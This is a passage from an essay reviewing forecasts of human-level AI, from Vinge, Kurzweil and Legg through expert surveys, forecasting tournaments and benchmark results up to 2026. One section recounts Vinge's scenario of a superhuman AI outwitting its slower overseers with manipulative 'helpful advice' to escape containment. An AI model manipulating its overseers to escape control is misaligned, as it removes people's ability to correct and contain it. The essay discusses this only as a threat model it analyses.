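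### Vinge's window

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought this intelligence would then drive progress, including the design of still better minds, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He called its creation the Singularity because he expected people's old ways of predicting the future to stop working once it drove progress.

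The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but his window runs until 2030. In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other results from ten days of that month. It still concluded that the Singularity had not arrived, because human researchers set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. That is a fair reading of Vinge, who meant general superiority over people, not just superiority in mathematics.

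He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He expected improving human intelligence with computers to be much easier than building a mind from scratch. So far, AI has advanced much faster than any of the alternatives.

Vinge thought that thinking machines also depended on software, which would probably involve many false starts. In that case, they would arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He also described how failure could be recognised. If neurons were far more powerful than most people believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work. Legg's graph of the fastest supercomputers showed no such levelling off by the end of 2009.

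Vinge was much more worried than Moravec. He wrote that the human race might become extinct, and that this might not be the most frightening outcome, since people treat animals in many ways short of killing them. He doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked his readers to imagine being a prisoner, held in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than the prisoner did. The prisoner would get a year of thought in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that after several such years the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

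He did not think built-in rules would work either. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. Laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

Vinge's arguments do not depend on whether superhuman intelligence arrives in 2023, 2030 or 2100. His argument about competition is the stronger one, and Good gave much the same reason when he changed his mind five years later. The story of the prisoner shows why a fast thinker would be hard to contain, but it assumes that a machine would want to get out, as a prisoner does. Vinge did not explain why it would, and Wiener left the same gap in his comparison with Greek slaves.

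### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based them on what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that evolution, technology and computing all speed up along the same kind of curve.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by imagining slightly different histories. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. Such accidents could easily have changed the dates, so they concluded that the law was almost certainly wrong as a general account of history. It held up much better when they limited it to computing, because it is hard to think of a plausible accident that would have left a modern technological society intact for fifty years but stopped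 its computers from improving exponentially.

They also split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order and counted one as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 27 per cent were "true", 15 per cent "weakly true", 14 per cent "weakly false" and 32 per cent "false". The volunteers could not classify the remaining 11 per cent.

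That makes 42 per cent at least weakly true. Kurzweil's own reviews gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The second score is the source of the 86 per cent accuracy figure that, according to *futurist predictions*, people often repeat. He discusses all 147 predictions in the Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*. The reviewers divided the book into different statements, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to explain without generous marking. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score because their wording is vague.

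Armstrong and colleagues were still impressed by 42 per cent, since many of the predictions were quite specific and made ten years ahead. They were less impressed by the self-scoring, which suggested that Kurzweil learned little from his mistakes. They advised trusting his extrapolation of computing trends more than his personal judgement.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse. 34 volunteers assessed 105 of them, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were strongly wrong. Kurzweil had a mixed record at ten years and a poor one at twenty. His date of 2029, which was thirty years away when the book came out, could still be right, but his record is not a good reason to believe it.

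### Legg's forecasts

Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In December 2009, he wrote that for the past ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but his average estimate was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg used the hardware trend differently from Moravec. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He was optimistic because neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, which AI researchers already understood fairly well. He saw the cortex as the hard part, but guessed that within ten years deep networks and related methods would be good enough to fill its role.

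A reader, Carl Shulman, objected to the narrow range. He wrote that other people with similar knowledge disagreed strongly, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent confident. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar estimates, but conceded that they were probably a biased sample. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050, which allowed for a much later arrival than his earlier range had.

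In the same interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction soon after it reached human level, he replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Two of Legg's shorter-term forecasts missed narrowly. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, but none passed that mark on the standard test until 2022. At the end of 2011, he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could play games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm.

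Legg now distinguishes two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can do everything the human mind can, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026) reported a later estimate of over 50 per cent, provisionally 65 per cent.

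He therefore does not think minimal AGI has arrived yet, so by his own standard the year he considered most likely in 2009 was wrong. But if it arrives in 2027, the average date in his forecast will have been right to within a year, eighteen years in advance. However, "minimal AGI" is arguably an easier target than the "roughly human level AGI" he forecast in 2009.

### Where the dates stand

| Forecast | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
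|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: machines equal to people, after a crash programme | Perhaps within ten years | Missed, though nobody ran the programme |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ operations a second in home computers | Before 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999: general-purpose household robots | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999: robots with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open |
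| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Legg, 2009: human-level AI | Likeliest in 2025 | Missed |
| Legg, 2009: human-level AI | 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Open |
| Legg, 2011: proto-AGI | By the end of 2019 | Missed by about three years |
| Legg, November 2026: minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | Open |

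Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all chose dates close to 2030, but they did not reach them independently. Vinge based his date largely on a hardware trend for which he cited Moravec, and Legg had considered Kurzweil's claims about how fast computers were improving. If one of them was wrong to rely on the trend, the others probably were too.

Forecasters still base their models on computing power, but they now include what developers spend on training. In their RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central estimates from these models fall in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens, because too few forecasts have been resolved to show how well calibrated the field's methods are.

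## Collections of predictions and expert surveys, 1972 to 2026

Since 2012 several researchers have tried to collect all the published forecasts of human-level AI they could find, not just the famous ones, and others have surveyed AI researchers directly. In the main collection, forecasters most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, but most of them belonged to a few small groups. Survey respondents tend to give later dates, and their answers can shift by decades with the wording of the question.

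### Ninety-five dates

The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, paid two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 from 1950 onwards. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and where a forecaster gave a year a 50 per cent chance, he took that year. He did not adjust the dates of the few forecasts that concerned superintelligence or something less than human-level AI. He had to guess what phrases such as "within thirty years" meant, because they can refer to a date thirty years away or to a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away.

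Forecasts commonly differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work look important, but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the researcher's career. Another, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 forecasts and rejected it because only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

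The paper gave good reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 2040 may have to wait until 2040 to find out whether they were right. People are also much better at predicting how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. One of the paper's examples of a problem that needed a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open until November 2026.

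### The error about experts

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. By their count, 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39 per cent) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away.

The comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that one column recorded how each person had arrived at the forecast, and that "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. Exactly 62 forecasts had that entry, and the paper had counted 62 experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

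"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a layman who relied on experts could count as an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the Life journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

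Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, this time by the forecaster's field. "AGI researchers" here means people who worked specifically on general intelligence, which most AI researchers at the time did not.

| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years away | Dates more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
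| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers' predictions resemble those of futurists, while other AI researchers are less likely to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. The data therefore no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference to a forecast, but they do not show that experts forecast well. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about the problem, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimistic.

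### Whether the date keeps receding

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* analyses 65 forecasts to check the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. To get this set, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, forecasts that one person had made less than ten years apart, and some biased or irrelevant entries from the original collection, then added a few missing forecasts.

The date of a forecast had almost no linear relationship with how many years away the forecaster put human-level AI (correlation 0.13). Forecasts made before 2000 also looked much like those made after.

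Most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about the long run, even though the result seems to support the joke. A sensible forecaster can also keep giving the same number of years without dodging the question. Suppose someone thinks AI needs a breakthrough that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it has happened reaches 50 per cent after about 23 years, and if it hasn't happened ten years later, the same reasoning gives another 23 years. After enough disappointments, though, the forecaster should start to lower the 3 per cent estimate.

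All six forecasts from before 1980 allowed less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been about 1.6 per cent, the same as getting six heads in six coin tosses. So the early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic, and their failures are weaker evidence against later forecasts than they would be if later forecasters had predicted in the same way.

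Armstrong and Sotala also compared all 95 forecasts with the 15 that had already failed. The two sets looked alike, which led them to suspect that recent forecasts suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that short-range forecasts come due sooner, so more of them have already failed. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Lists of failed predictions, including websites that collect them, will therefore make forecasters seem to have expected AI sooner than they did.

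### Who made the forecasts

Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists; a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or corresponded with people who did; and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, among them Shane Legg.

The search may have caused some of this. MIRI paid for it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in mainstream machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection, which would include the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

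The forecasters may not have been predicting the same event. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that "human-level AI" could mean a near-perfect replica of a person, or software that does a job more cheaply without resembling a person. Some people required consciousness, others only enough calculating power. So two forecasters who gave dates thirty years apart might still have agreed about the pace of research.

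### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power. The small number is surprising at first, because the field's second great boom came in the early 1980s.

That boom was mostly in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow job. The program that configured computer orders was one of these. By 1988, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain began to fund AI research again. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the AI industry grew from a few million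 dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Enthusiasts promised far more than they delivered. A 1984 article in Fortune dismissed as fantasy the hope for a system that would pool the knowledge of medical specialists and diagnose better than any doctor. Even that system would only have diagnosed illnesses. A critic who claims that AI researchers promised human-level machines in the 1960s, failed, and made the same promise in the 1980s is counting a commercial disappointment as a failed forecast of human-level AI.

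The Fifth Generation is harder to classify because "intelligent computers" could mean almost anything. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed. He notes that a 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer with the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about how badly simple programs worked. He still concludes that the boom was mainly about narrow products.

Leading researchers were also much more careful than they had been in the 1960s. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank complained that expert systems relied on twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. Patrick Winston of MIT worried that a fad would create romantic expectations and then great disappointment. The 1980s are good evidence that companies oversell AI, but not that experts kept predicting human-level machines.

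### What surveys found before 2016

Surveys include people who would never publish their own predictions. The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Asked when they expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50.

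By the end of 2022, the first two groups had been wrong and the largest group had been right. The survey was crude, because nobody asked the respondents how confident they were and it seems to have had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 had to choose one or the other.

AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave roughly the same dates as the statements, and the rest gave later dates. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at about a decade. A record of only published forecasts will therefore make AI researchers look more optimistic than they are.

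Who answers a survey can skew its results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. They expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Armstrong's table shows that AGI researchers tend to give early dates.

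*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys since 1972 and reports that all the combined forecasts fell after 2030. The 1972 survey is an exception if its middle answer, fifty years, means 2022. None of the dates from the later surveys has arrived, so none can yet count as a failed prediction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run larger surveys with nearly identical questions. For the first, they wrote to every author at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 people replied, or 21 per cent. The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation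 better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace (2022) first reported the 2060 date as 2059, before small corrections to the data moved it by a year. The date for every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but they found no sign that this had much effect. The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys.

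The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2023 put full automation of occupations 69 years after the point when machines can do every task. Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND study that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Others may have become more cautious because they first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

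A smaller change in the wording also made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an advance had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within a set number of years, such as 20. The two versions should give the same answer, but in 2023 the first produced an estimate of 17 years until machines can do every task, and the second 34. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

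People with a settled view would not change it by 17 years just because the question was asked in a different form. Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer. Most of them work on narrower problems, such as helping robot arms assemble cars.

Respondents also don't seem to base their date for human-level AI on their views about smaller steps. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, while their date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. Some difference is natural because distant dates have more room to move, but in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the two moved in opposite directions. Researchers in that survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had expected it in 2059. Yet when 49 of the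 2016 respondents answered the main question again, their combined date for machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that shift could be chance.

Alexander also checked whether predicted dates move later as time passes. From 2016 to 2022, the median date for the 32 tasks moved three years later. This is halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead, which would have moved the date by six years.

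The predicted date for machines doing every task has not receded in this way. It was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last figure is in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common, but a habit of always predicting "about twenty years" can't explain the fall from 45 years.

### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined more strictly than most earlier surveys had. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least nine tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

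Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, to which both groups gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI moves to about 2057. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a 62.5 per cent chance given arrival this century (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is midway between the experts' estimates of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The 2057 date is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

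The experts were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when AGI would arrive. The panel could take years to agree after it arrives, but this wording at least lets somebody settle the question later.

Other forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers. Their target is narrower than the panel's, and they had seen six more months of evidence, but these differences can't fully explain a gap of more than twenty years. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely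 about when AGI will arrive.

There is some evidence that the panel is too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, gave a median expert forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the report came out.

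## Forecasts scored since 2016: errors in both directions

Besides predicting when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters have answered narrower questions whose outcomes are now known, such as how well AI would do on a mathematics test by June 2022. In 2021 and 2022 they badly underestimated progress on such tests, but their forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Predictions that AI would soon take over whole jobs have been premature, but forecasters also underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

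### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score AI systems. Two of them tested language models. MATH consists of problems from competitions for the best American high-school students, and the leading model solved 6.9 per cent of them. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The leading model scored 44 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

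In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper stressed that both tests are hard for people too. Computer science students who tried MATH scored between 40 and 90 per cent.

Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
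| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the 90 per cent confidence ranges. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50 per cent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that pace surprisingly fast.

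The forecasters had some excuses. The prize money came to about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. The 50.3 per cent result also came out on the day of the deadline. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to a second group, who had a good record and no limit on their ranges, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave it only about a one in four chance of being above 50 per cent by then, so low pay and clumsy software can't explain the whole miss.

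Only the score for resisting altered images fell below its forecast. Steinhardt worried that AI was becoming more capable faster than it was becoming safer, but a four-point shortfall on one test is weak evidence for that.

By June 2023 the best scores had risen to 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU. Both were near the middle of the forecast ranges Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score.

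### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about what AI could do, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

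| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad, a competition for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Both groups had thought this very unlikely, though the experts gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four surprises resulted from better language models, so anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on every question in the table.

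The forecasters were far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not simply expect all technology to move slowly. The median superforecaster expected these machines to capture 320,000 tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

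Taken individually, neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly.

Sempere explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* why this can mislead. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 2 per cent a year. A forecaster who always says zero will usually have a better record than one who says 2 per cent for decades, until the pandemic comes. Sempere suspects that people who practise on short-term questions learn to expect little change. That habit would help them on most of the questions in such a tournament but lead them astray on AI.

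### Mixed results

Forecasters did not underestimate everything about AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. He checked where each outcome fell within the forecasters' predicted range. If the forecasters were unbiased, the outcomes should have been spread evenly, with about as many in the top tenth of the range as in the bottom tenth.

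He found no sign of bias across all 69 questions taken together. But the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. Their forecasts for economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly high, though chance could explain that.

This could mean AI improves quickly on tests while its effect on the world lags behind. Prieto doubts the evidence is strong enough to show this. Some questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any half-year depends on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 or soon after.

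In a later survey, at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results. The respondents expected very fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most of those who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. The first column of figures shows the survey's starting values, updated for the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model.

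| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
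| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had lowered the models' scores on that benchmark. But its later page, "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), reports that OpenAI audited many of the benchmark's tests and found that they rejected correct solutions, so the scores may understate how well the models did.

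Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of those ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but for revenue only 58 per cent did.

Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even the bolder respondents, who would have tripled that figure, would have predicted only about $19 billion.

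Cotra answered the same survey and made similar mistakes. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue prediction of about $17 billion was too low. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### The pace of 2026

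In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20 per cent chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the ten by then (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). She scored the forecasts early, in August, with a lot of help from two AI models, and published the results in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

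By then AI had clearly done two of the tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game without special training, and several systems had earned perfect scores in that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. But nobody had reported an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from managing the harder version, a wedding with 100 guests. Cotra thought such milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

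One of the 20 per cent tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In August Cotra called this ambiguous, because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions but might not have been able to explain the results well enough. Two months later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model had worked mostly from a single prompt per problem. Scott Aaronson described the model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science, in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The proof easily meets Cotra's standard, so by October AI had done something she had thought unlikely in January.

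The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. People guided the work, VentureBeat reported, so it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October manuscripts. But it is much stronger evidence of what AI can contribute to mathematics than an olympiad medal, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance four years earlier.

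Progress was just as fast on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. It consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) released "ARC-AGI-3", people could solve every environment, while the leading AI systems scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. It scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". A score can therefore depend heavily on the software around a model, but even the lower score is a very large gain for eight months.

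AI may also have caught up with the forecasters. ForecastBench compares the predictions of AI systems with those that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level.

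Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the test is fundamentally flawed and that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters on Metaculus still beat AI systems by a large margin. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the Metaculus results are a good reason to treat this milestone as unsettled.

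### Hinton's radiologists

The best-known forecast that was too fast came from Hinton, who told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes a qualification that people often omit, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," but those ten years have now passed too.

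The United States has about 10 per cent more active radiologists than it had in 2016, an economist told Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and employers still could not find enough of them. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year.

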